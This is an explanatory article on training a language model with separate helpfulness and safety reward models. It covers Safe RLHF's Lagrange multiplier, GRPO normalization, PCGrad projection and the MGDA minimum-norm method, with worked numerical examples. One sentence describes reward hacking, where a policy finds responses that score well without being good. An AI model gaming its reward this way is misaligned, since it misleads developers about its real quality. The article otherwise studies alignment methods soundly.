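# Gradient surgery and conflict-averse updates in RLHF with several reward models

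## How is one model trained on helpfulness and safety rewards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers usually want the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content, and many use one scoring model to measure helpfulness and another to measure safety. The standard method adds the two scores with fixed weights and trains the model to increase the total. Gradient surgery and conflict-averse updates are alternatives from multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks. They compute a separate direction of parameter change for each score, then combine the directions using a rule that depends on the angle between them, their lengths, or both.

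### From preferences to a parameter update

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and fit a reward model to this preference data. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and updates the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

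The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, R(x, y). Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Because this formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no inherent meaning, which matters when a developer wants to set a limit on harm.

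In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, π_θ, with parameters θ, and the quantity to raise is the expected reward J(θ) of the responses it produces. Sampling is not differentiable, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the gradient of J into an average that sampled responses can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

Each response contributes to the gradient the direction that would make it more probable, multiplied by its reward. Estimates from a few samples are noisy, so a common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the batch's average reward. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the response scored than expected.

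Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to compute an advantage for each token. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO, introduced in the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

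Both algorithms reuse a batch of responses for several gradient steps, and by the second step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handled this with the clipped surrogate. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A be the advantage. The token's term in the objective is

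min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

with ε around 0.2. The gradient of this term is zero in two cases: when A is positive and ρ already exceeds 1 + ε, and when A is negative and ρ has already fallen below 1 − ε. In both cases the policy has moved far enough in the desired direction. Elsewhere the token contributes an ordinary policy-gradient term. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

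Finally, training includes a penalty, with strength β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy of the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it. PPO implementations typically subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. This choice matters little with one reward, but with two, a developer who includes the penalty in both rewards gives their gradients a shared component, which affects any comparison between them.

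### A reward model and a cost model

A single preference label mixes helpfulness and safety before training begins. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who must give one ranking has to decide which matters more. The paper's annotators instead labeled each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

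Dai and colleagues used the two sets of rankings to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, where a higher cost means a more harmful response. The cost model's loss has an extra term that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which a pure preference model lacks, so the language model can be trained to maximize expected reward while keeping cost at or below zero.

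Ideally every response would satisfy the constraint, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average cost. They require J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0, with the margin d set to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the two later rounds. The average can meet this constraint even if some responses are harmful, as long as enough others have very low cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that try to address this problem. HC-RLHF replaces the expectation with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

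To solve the constrained problem, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on harm:

min over θ, max over λ of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy takes a step on the combined objective, and then ln λ changes by α · λ · J_C, where α is a learning rate and J_C is estimated from a moving average of recent costs. λ grows when average cost exceeds the limit, which gives safety more weight in the next policy step, and shrinks when average cost is below the limit. The combined loss is also multiplied by 1/(1 + λ), so if safety is written as a reward, −C, the update gives helpfulness the weight 1/(1 + λ) and safety the weight λ/(1 + λ). The two weights are equal at λ = 1, and safety has three quarters of the weight at λ = 3. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost,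 which keeps the penalty's strength at β/2 for every value of λ.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because every round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to attack the model. A narrower comparison, judged by GPT-4, tested the multiplier against fixed weights, using the reward R − νC with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 5 and above or 0.5 and below improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. The grid was coarse, with nothing between 2 and 5, so the comparison doesn't show how a more finely tuned weight would have done.

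### When adding rewards equals adding gradients

Most work with several rewards uses the simpler scheme of fixed weights, also known as linear scalarization. Write r_H for the helpfulness reward and r_S for the safety reward, with weights w_H and w_S. Let g_H and g_S be the objective gradients, meaning the gradients of the policy objectives built from each reward alone, both written so that a step along them raises that reward. The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so

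E[ (w_H r_H + w_S r_S) · ∇log π_θ ] = w_H g_H + w_S g_S

In a plain policy gradient, the gradient of a weighted sum of the helpfulness and safety rewards equals the same weighted sum of their separate gradients. This still holds after subtracting a mean baseline, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. Computing the two gradients separately is therefore useful only if the developer does something with them other than add them with fixed weights.

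The standard deviation in GRPO breaks the equality. Suppose GRPO runs on the weighted sum, and let s_H, s_S and s_sum be the standard deviations, within one group of responses, of the helpfulness reward, the safety reward and the weighted sum. If A_H and A_S are the advantages that GRPO would compute from each reward alone, then the advantage from the sum is

A_sum = w_H (s_H / s_sum) · A_H + w_S (s_S / s_sum) · A_S

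The effective weights differ from one prompt to the next. If every sampled response to a harmless question gets the same safety score, then s_S is zero, s_sum equals w_H s_H, and the advantage reduces to A_H. Helpfulness then has an effective weight of 1 on that prompt, even if the developer gave it a weight of 0.1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a related loss of information. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and two responses per prompt, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both normalize to (−0.71, 0.71), although the second response earned one reward in the first case and both in the second. Their method normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives (−1.41, 1.41) in the second case, and then normalizes the sums over the whole batch. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that this is still implicit reward weighting. The objection holds algebraically,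 because dividing a reward by its own standard deviation is the same as giving it a weight.

Separate normalization also recovers less than Liu and colleagues suggest in one of their examples. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1 and GRPO assigns each an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that their method yields non-zero advantages here. This is true for each reward separately, but the two lists of advantages are exact negatives of each other, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

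Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as the Dr. GRPO variant does, makes summing the rewards equivalent to summing their gradients again, but it does not necessarily improve training. In five runs on a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO without the division matched their own method's gains in correctness but failed to converge on the second reward, which checked the output's format.

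The order of operations also matters for clipping. A developer can combine the advantages and then clip once, as Liu and colleagues do, or clip each reward's objective separately and then combine them, as Dai and colleagues do in their published formulas. Consider a token with ρ = 1.3 and ε = 0.2, whose response has a helpfulness advantage of +2 and a safety advantage of −1. The combined advantage is +1 and ρ is above the upper limit of 1.2, so a single clip removes the token from the update. Separate clipping removes only the helpfulness term. A negative advantage is clipped only when ρ is below the lower limit of 0.8, so the safety term remains and lowers the token's probability.

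This discrepancy appears only after the first gradient step on a batch. At the first step, ρ equals 1 for every token, so no token is clipped and the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order. The size of the effect depends on how fast the policy changes and on the number of steps per batch, which Lambert says is commonly one to four.

Separate clipping can also cause a sign error. The formulas in *Safe RLHF* apply the same minimum to the cost advantage as to the reward advantage, although training is supposed to lower cost. Read literally, they stop the gradient for tokens that have moved toward higher cost and never stop it for tokens that have moved toward lower cost, which is the reverse of what PPO's clip should do. Converting the cost into a safety reward before clipping avoids this problem. Here, g_S always denotes the gradient of such a reward.

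Within a single step, projection, minimum-norm and conflict-averse rules still amount to reweighting the rewards, as long as they treat the model's parameters as one long vector, because they all build their output from the same two gradients. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026), a method that clips each reward's objective separately, makes this explicit. Its combined gradient is ω_H g_H + ω_S g_S, where the two coefficients are numbers computed from the gradients' lengths and inner product. Differentiating the weighted sum of the two clipped objectives with those numbers held fixed gives exactly the same update. The coefficients change at every minibatch.

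Safe RLHF also reweights the two gradients, but its multiplier λ depends on the average cost of recent responses, regardless of whether the gradients conflict. A gradient rule depends on the geometry of the current minibatch's gradients. It has no direct measure of how harmful the responses are, so it can't distinguish a model that is already safe enough from one that isn't, except insofar as the difference shows up in the gradients.

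### Conflict and Pareto stationarity

A small step of size η along a direction v changes the helpfulness objective by about η(g_H · v) and the safety objective by about η(g_S · v), where g_H and g_S are the gradients of the two objectives. The gradients conflict when g_H · g_S is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other objective to first order. Otherwise they are compatible. Dividing g_H · g_S by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones and does not depend on the lengths.

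Take a model with only two parameters and the gradients

g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1)

The inner product of the helpfulness gradient g_H and the safety gradient g_S is −4. Their lengths are 4 and √2, so their cosine similarity is −0.71 and they conflict. Their plain sum is (3, 1), which has an inner product of 12 with g_H and −2 with g_S. A step along the sum therefore raises helpfulness and lowers safety, even though the two have equal weight, because g_H is almost three times as long as g_S.

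A weighted sum can raise both rewards even when their gradients conflict, and in this example other weights would do so. If helpfulness has weight 1 and safety has weight w, the update direction is (4 − w, w). Its inner products are 16 − 4w with the helpfulness gradient and 2w − 4 with the safety gradient. Both are positive when 2 < w < 4. At w = 3, the direction is (1, 3) and both rewards rise. At w = 5, helpfulness falls instead of safety.

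Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a version of this test that uses rewards instead of gradients. They consider a small shift in each prompt's response probabilities toward higher combined scores, with a KL penalty on the shift. To first order, each reward rises if its covariance with the combined score across sampled responses, averaged over prompts, is positive, and falls if it is negative. For a weighted sum, the covariance for safety is w_H Cov(r_S, r_H) + w_S Var(r_S), which has the same form as the inner product above.

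Their illustration has two possible responses. Suppose a full answer to a borderline request scores 3 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, while a refusal scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. The model produces each half the time. With equal weights, the total reward is 3 for the answer and 1 for the refusal. The covariance of safety with the total is −0.5, and every step moves probability from the refusal to the answer until the expected safety score reaches 0. The covariance test assumes that the step adjusts each prompt's responses independently. In a real model, all prompts share parameters, so an update that makes answers to cooking questions more helpful can change how the model responds to questions about poisons. An inner product between gradients captures such effects.

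In the two-response case, no choice of weights raises both rewards, because any shift of probability that raises one lowers the other. Multi-objective optimization has terms for this situation, which *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines for language models. One set of parameters dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A set of parameters is Pareto optimal if no other set dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that Pareto-optimal parameters reach. Developers who use weighted sums approximate it by training one model for each of many weightings.

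Pareto optimality depends on every possible setting of the parameters, so nobody can check it for a large network. Pareto stationarity is a local condition that holds at a point if no direction has a positive inner product with every objective gradient. With two rewards, this happens only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but not every Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal. For example, if the helpfulness gradient is zero and the safety gradient is not, the point is stationary, but a finite step might still improve both rewards.

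Suppose the model in the two-response case could also produce a third response, which declines the dangerous part of the request and helps with the rest, scoring 2 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. Moving probability from the refusal to this response raises helpfulness, and moving probability from the full answer to it raises safety but slightly lowers helpfulness. Together, the two shifts raise both rewards if they are in the right proportion, so the point is no longer stationary.

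The gradients in the running example also conflict without being opposite, so a range of weights works. For any two conflicting gradients, the safety weight relative to helpfulness must lie between |g_H · g_S| / ‖g_S‖² and ‖g_H‖² / |g_H · g_S|, which are 2 and 4 in the example. The upper limit is 1/cos² times the lower one, where cos is the cosine similarity. This factor is 2 at a cosine similarity of −0.71 and about 1.2 at −0.9. At −1 the range closes and the point is Pareto stationary. The gradients change with every minibatch, so a weight inside the range at one step can be outside it at the next.

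## How does gradient projection work?

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), a rule that rebalances the objectives at each minibatch using only their gradients. They designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as labeling images or controlling a robot arm. It adds no settings beyond the optimizer's own.

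### The PCGrad rule

PCGrad takes the two objective gradients from the current minibatch and computes their inner product. If the result is zero or positive, the gradients are compatible and PCGrad simply adds them. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient its component along the other:

g_H′ = g_H − (g_H · g_S / ‖g_S‖²) · g_S

g_S′ = g_S − (g_H · g_S / ‖g_H‖²) · g_H

Both formulas use the original gradients. The projected helpfulness gradient g_H′ is perpendicular to g_S, so a small step along it leaves safety unchanged to first order. Likewise, a small step along g_S′ leaves helpfulness unchanged. PCGrad adds the two projected gradients and passes the sum to the optimizer.

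In the running example, g_H = (4, 0), g_S = (−1, 1) and their inner product is −4. The projected helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the projected safety gradient is (−1, 1) + ¼ · (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), has an inner product of 8 with g_H and 1 with g_S, so both rewards rise, whereas the plain sum (3, 1) lowered safety.

When two objectives conflict, the PCGrad update has a positive inner product with both gradients, g_H and g_S, unless they point in exactly opposite directions. The inner products are ‖g_H‖²(1 − cos²) and ‖g_S‖²(1 − cos²) respectively, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Both are zero when cos is −1.

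The update in the example is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with coefficients of 1.25 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Their ratio is 2.4, which is inside the range of 2 to 4. The shorter gradient gets the larger coefficient. Projection changes the direction of the update only when the gradients differ in length. When they have equal length, the coefficients are equal, and PCGrad only multiplies the plain sum by 1 + |cos|, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

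With three or more objectives, PCGrad makes a working copy of each objective's gradient. It compares each copy with the original gradients of the other objectives, one at a time and in random order, and projects the copy whenever the two conflict. It then adds up the copies.

The order matters because a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose a third reward, for brevity, has the gradient (0, −2). If PCGrad compares helpfulness with safety first, the working copy becomes (2, 2), which conflicts with brevity. The next projection turns it into (2, 0), which conflicts with safety again. In the other order, the copy ends as (2, 2) and conflicts with brevity. The second projection undoes the first whenever the two other objectives conflict with each other, because projecting against an objective adds a positive multiple of its gradient. A random order prevents any one objective from always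 coming last, but the guarantee for two objectives no longer holds with three, and PCGrad can lower one reward even where some other direction would raise them all.

### When projection beats the plain sum

The plain sum of the two gradients is the steepest direction for the total of the two objectives even when the gradients conflict, so conflict alone is no reason to abandon it. Yu and colleagues argue that the sum fails when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, its objective gains less and the other objective loses more than one would predict from the gradients.

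The first theorem about PCGrad applies to two convex losses whose total has curvature of at most L. With a step size of at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so PCGrad stops, while gradient descent on the total loss would keep moving in the direction of the longer gradient.

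This matters to a developer who uses weights to choose a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Multiplying a gradient by a positive weight does not change its direction, so PCGrad can stop where the two gradients are exactly opposite, whatever the weights are. Yu and colleagues argue that minibatch noise makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely, and they report no slow convergence in practice. Progress still slows when the gradients are nearly opposite. At a cosine similarity of −0.9, the factor 1 − cos² is 0.19, so each objective improves about a fifth as fast as it would if the update were its gradient alone.

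A second theorem, which does not require convexity, gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than one plain-sum step does. Let η be the step size and ℓ a lower limit on the curvature along the plain-sum step, with ℓ ≤ L. The conditions are

cos ≤ −Φ, where Φ = 2‖g_H‖‖g_S‖ / (‖g_H‖² + ‖g_S‖²)

ℓ ≥ ξL, where ξ = (1 − cos²) · ‖g_H − g_S‖² / ‖g_H + g_S‖²

η ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξL)

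Φ equals 1 for gradients of equal length and falls toward 0 as the lengths diverge, so the more the lengths differ, the less conflict the first condition requires. The running example meets this condition, with a cosine of −0.71 and Φ of 0.63. It fails the second condition because ξ is 1.3 and ℓ cannot exceed L, so the theorem does not cover it, even though projection made safety rise instead of fall. If the helpfulness gradient were twice as long, (8, 0), ξ would be 0.82 and the second condition could hold, but the step size would have to be at least 11/L.

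The third condition implies a very large step size, always at least 2/L, so the two theorems never apply to the same step. It also implies a step size above 2/ℓ, at which the plain-sum step overshoots and increases the total loss. The theorem thus shows that PCGrad does better than a step that overshoots, but a smaller learning rate would prevent the overshoot without any projection. Yu and colleagues checked the conditions on conflict, length and curvature during training on two robot tasks, and found that these conditions often held before the policy began to solve the second task. They do not report checking the condition on step size.

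The experiments are better evidence for the method. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. A single policy trained without PCGrad learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. Training a separate policy for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

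Yu and colleagues also tested two partial versions of PCGrad. One combined the direction of the PCGrad update with the length of the plain sum of gradients, and the other combined the length of the PCGrad update with the direction of the plain sum. Both did worse than the full rule, and the length-only version did much worse. This suggests the change of direction matters most, which fits the algebra for two objectives.

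### Giving one objective priority

PCGrad treats its objectives as equals. A developer who gives one of them priority can use one-sided projection, which keeps the primary gradient g_p intact and projects only the secondary gradient g_a:

update = g_p + g_a − (g_p · g_a / ‖g_p‖²) · g_p

Fang and colleagues use this rule in ORPG and derive the projected gradient as the closest vector to g_a that does not oppose g_p. The update's inner product with g_p is ‖g_p‖², the same as when training on the primary objective alone.

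With safety as the primary objective, the update in the running example is (−1, 1) + (2, 2) = (1, 3). It equals the weighted sum with a safety weight of 3, and it raises both rewards.

With helpfulness as the primary objective, the update is (4, 0) + (0, 1) = (4, 1). Helpfulness rises, but the inner product with the safety gradient is −3, so safety still falls, and faster than under the plain sum, where the inner product was −2. The projection adds a quarter of the helpfulness gradient to the safety gradient, which raises the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 1.25 and leaves the weight on safety at 1.

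One-sided projection therefore protects the primary objective only. The secondary one rises if its gradient is long enough relative to the primary gradient, specifically if

‖g_a‖ / ‖g_p‖ > |cos| / (1 − cos²)

In the example, the secondary objective improves only if its gradient is more than 1.41 times as long as the primary objective's gradient. Helpfulness rises when it is the secondary objective, because its gradient is 2.83 times as long as the safety gradient. If safety is secondary instead, the ratio is 0.35 and safety falls.

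When safety is the primary objective, its gradient keeps at least its full weight at every step, however safe the model already is, whereas Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm.

### Projection with helpfulness and safety rewards

In Meta-World, each task has its own data. In RLHF with two reward models, both models usually score the same responses, so the two gradients are computed from the same samples and differ only in the advantages that multiply them. Fang and colleagues work in this setting, and theirs is the only one of the three adaptations described here that was tested on helpfulness and safety rewards.

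If the gradients conflict, ORPG applies PCGrad when the objectives have equal priority and one-sided projection when one has priority over the other. If the gradients are compatible, it uses a separate rule that moderates the influence of the longer one.

ORPG adds the gradient of the KL penalty only once, after combining the reward gradients, so the penalty does not affect the conflict test. For helpfulness and safety, Fang and colleagues turned the penalty off and gave the two objectives equal standing, so their conflict rule was ordinary PCGrad.

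The ORPG experiments tested one-sided projection only on mathematics, where a reward for correct answers took priority over a reward for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Each variant was trained three times from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and accuracy was averaged over five benchmarks. Adding one-sided projection to the plain sum changed accuracy from 66.04% to 66.15%, less than the standard deviation between runs of either variant. Projection appeared to help more when combined with ORPG's rule for compatible gradients, where accuracy was 66.66% with projection and 65.46% without. These results give little reason to expect much from one-sided projection alone, and they do not show how it would perform with safety as the primary objective.

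### Projecting module by module

Testing for conflict across the whole model can hide differences between its parts. The inner product of two gradients over all parameters is the sum of their inner products over the model's modules, such as the attention block or the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block in each layer. Suppose a model has two modules. If their inner products are −4 and 5, the total is 1, so PCGrad does not correct the conflict in the first module. If they are −4 and 1, the total is −3, so PCGrad alters the gradients in both modules, including the second, where they were compatible.

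In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the conflict test and the projection separately within each module. They argue that conflicts should be concentrated in some modules because transformer components have specialized functions, with MLP blocks closely tied to stored knowledge and attention blocks to routing information. In their measurements during training, conflict varied considerably between modules.

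With two objectives, the combined update still cannot lower either one to first order, because no module contributes a negative amount to the update's inner product with either objective's gradient. However, the update is generally no longer one that a single weighted reward would produce, because each module has its own pair of coefficients. For example, safety could count three times as much as helpfulness in one attention block and equally in the next.

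Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a GRPO-type objective, first on mathematics and open-ended chat, then on those two plus instruction following. They rewarded mathematics responses for correctness, chat responses by a reward model's score, and instruction-following responses by the share of constraints met. None of the rewards measured safety. Each reward applied to its own prompts, so the conflicts were between domains rather than between two judgments of the same response. The table shows average scores over eleven benchmarks.

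| Training domains | Model | Plain mixing | Whole-model projection | Per-module projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, chat | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Mathematics, chat | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Mathematics, chat, instructions | Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

The gains that Cai and colleagues emphasize, 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen, come from training on two domains. Ordinary PCGrad on the whole model achieved all but 0.1 and 0.7 points of those gains, and projecting by module added the rest. The case for projecting by module is stronger with three domains, where it scored 2.3 and 2.0 points above whole-model projection. On Qwen, though, it beat plain mixing by only 0.4 points, and whole-model projection did worse than plain mixing.

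The gains were also uneven, which the averages don't show. In the two-domain Qwen runs, about two thirds of the improvement over plain mixing came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate against reference answers rose from 26.2% to 59.3%. The mathematics average rose by only 1.1 points, and on Llama it fell by 0.6. The scores are reported without an estimate of variation between training runs, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

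Cai and colleagues also left some types of module out of the projection. Excluding the layer-normalization parameters, which rescale activations and make up the smallest share of the network, caused a large drop in both mathematics and chat performance. A developer who projected only the largest blocks to save effort would miss these parameters.

### Masking tokens before projecting

Another way to separate two rewards is to apply them to different parts of a response. *MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that reasons in text and then calls external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside services. It uses two rewards, neither of which concerns safety. One scores the relevance and coherence of the reasoning, and the other scores the format and correctness of the agent's actions.

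A plain sum of these rewards would reinforce every token according to both scores, so a well-formed tool call could reinforce the rambling text before it. Du and colleagues mask the advantages so that the reasoning advantage applies only to reasoning tokens and the action advantage only to tokens in tool calls and final answers. The two gradients come from different tokens but update the same parameters, so they can still conflict. When they do, MCPDisCo applies PCGrad's symmetric projection.

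This masking has no direct counterpart for helpfulness and safety, since both scores usually apply to the whole response. For example, the same words that make a refusal safer also make it less helpful.

Du and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 everyday tasks that require real tool servers. The untrained agent completed 15 tasks, the agent trained with masking but no projection completed 21, and the agent trained with the full method completed 25. A variant trained without masking completed 23. Du and colleagues list that variant in their ablation table as the full method minus the mask, but in the text they describe it as the baseline trained on the summed reward, so it is unclear whether it used projection.

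The full method completed four more tasks than masking alone, but this is weak evidence that projection helps, because each result comes from a single training run. Travel tasks account for more than the entire difference, with 6 of 12 completed by the full method and 1 of 12 by masking alone. Adding projection reduced the number of completed tasks by two in each of the leisure and lifestyle categories.

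## How does the minimum-norm method find a shared direction?

At every step, the minimum-norm method, which most papers call the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), considers all weighted averages of the objective gradients and uses the shortest one as the update. It does this whether or not the gradients conflict, whereas PCGrad adds the two objective gradients and alters them only when they conflict.

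Désidéri (2012) proposed the method in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* and proved that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. Part of the method's appeal was that it doesn't require anyone to choose weights, whereas training on a weighted sum typically requires a compute-intensive search over weights or a rule of thumb.

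### The shortest weighted average

With two rewards, MGDA looks for the weight α between 0 and 1 that minimizes

‖α g_H + (1 − α) g_S‖²

This is a quadratic function of α, and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = (g_S − g_H) · g_S / ‖g_H − g_S‖²

MGDA clips the result to the range [0, 1]. The update is d = α g_H + (1 − α) g_S. The weighted averages of two gradients form the line segment between their tips, and d is the point on that segment closest to the origin.

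In the running example, g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1), so α is 6/26, or 0.23, and the update is (0.15, 0.77). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.615, so both rewards rise at the same rate. The weight on safety is 3.33 times the weight on helpfulness, within the range of 2 to 4 where both rewards rise.

A non-zero solution always improves every objective, and the reason is geometric. Start at d and move a small fraction of the way toward one of the gradients, g_i. The new point is still a weighted average, so it cannot be shorter than d. The squared length changes at a rate of 2d · (g_i − d), which therefore cannot be negative. It follows that

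d · g_i ≥ ‖d‖²

If d is not zero, the right-hand side is positive, and a small enough step along d raises every reward. The argument holds for any number of objectives. If d is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops.

When both weights are above zero, d is perpendicular to the segment and the inequality becomes an equality, so both rewards increase at the rate ‖d‖². *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) equivalently describes MGDA as choosing, among all directions of a given length, the one whose smallest gain is largest.

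MGDA always gives two conflicting gradients positive weights, but it may give one of two compatible gradients zero weight. If the safety gradient were (1, 1) instead, the formula would give α = −0.2, which MGDA would raise to 0. The update would then be the safety gradient alone, even though the helpfulness gradient is longer. Helpfulness would still rise because the gradients are compatible.

With three or more objectives there is no such formula, so Sener and Koltun use an iterative solver, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It starts from equal weights, finds the gradient with the smallest inner product with the current weighted average, and shifts weight toward it. The two-gradient formula determines how much weight to shift. The solver uses only the inner products between gradients, so once those are computed, its running time does not depend on the size of the model.

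### Small gradients dominate

The weights depend heavily on the lengths of the gradients. When two gradients are perpendicular, their weights are inversely proportional to their squared lengths, so a gradient half as long as the other gets four times the weight. This effect is weaker when the gradients conflict, but it does not disappear.

Suppose the safety gradient in the running example shrinks to a tenth of its length, (−0.1, 0.1), because the model has almost finished learning to be safe. The weight on safety rises from 0.77 to 0.975, and the rate at which both rewards gain falls from 0.615 to 0.0095. Much of this drop comes from the shorter update, which a higher learning rate could offset. But even with a step of the same length as before, helpfulness would improve only about one-eighth as fast, although its gradient has not changed.

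Li and colleagues consider this backwards for aligning language models. The objective that is nearly optimized determines the direction of the update, and the objective that still needs work can improve no faster than the nearly optimized one.

In the extreme case, one gradient is zero, so the shortest weighted average is zero too. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) includes a two-parameter problem where this happens. Both losses reach their minimum at (0, 1), but the second loss is also at its minimum everywhere else on the unit circle. MGDA stalled near the circle, where the second gradient vanishes, even though moving along the circle would have lowered the first loss further. Adding the gradients with equal weights reached the shared minimum, but took 1,201 steps.

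The same thing could happen in RLHF if every response in a minibatch received the same safety score, for instance because all the prompts were harmless. The safety advantages would be zero, and so would the safety gradient. MGDA would give safety all the weight and make no update, so the model would learn nothing about helpfulness from that minibatch.

Results from computer vision fit this account, though test scores alone cannot confirm that the task with the shortest gradient dominated. Liu and colleagues compared methods on NYU-v2, a dataset of indoor scenes, with one network learning to segment objects, estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces. MGDA had the lowest average error on orientation, 24.88 degrees, and beat even a network trained on that task alone. It did worst on segmentation, scoring 30.47 while every other method scored at least 37.42.

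### Priorities and reward scales

MGDA has no setting for how much the developer values each reward. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes the problem as MGDA finding only one of many Pareto optimal solutions. It notes that Lin and colleagues generalized MGDA to produce a representative set of them, from which the developer can choose.

A single run of MGDA stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, which depends partly on the starting model. Two starting models can therefore end with different trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, and the developer has no direct control over either trade-off.

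Multiplying the safety reward by a weight greater than 1 before running MGDA makes safety gain more slowly relative to helpfulness, which is the opposite of the intended effect. MGDA equalizes the gains of the rewards it receives, so if the safety reward is doubled, the doubled reward gains as fast as helpfulness and the original safety reward gains only half as fast. In the running example, doubling the safety gradient to (−2, 2) changes the update to (0.4, 1.2). Helpfulness then gains at a rate of 1.6 and the original safety reward at 0.8.

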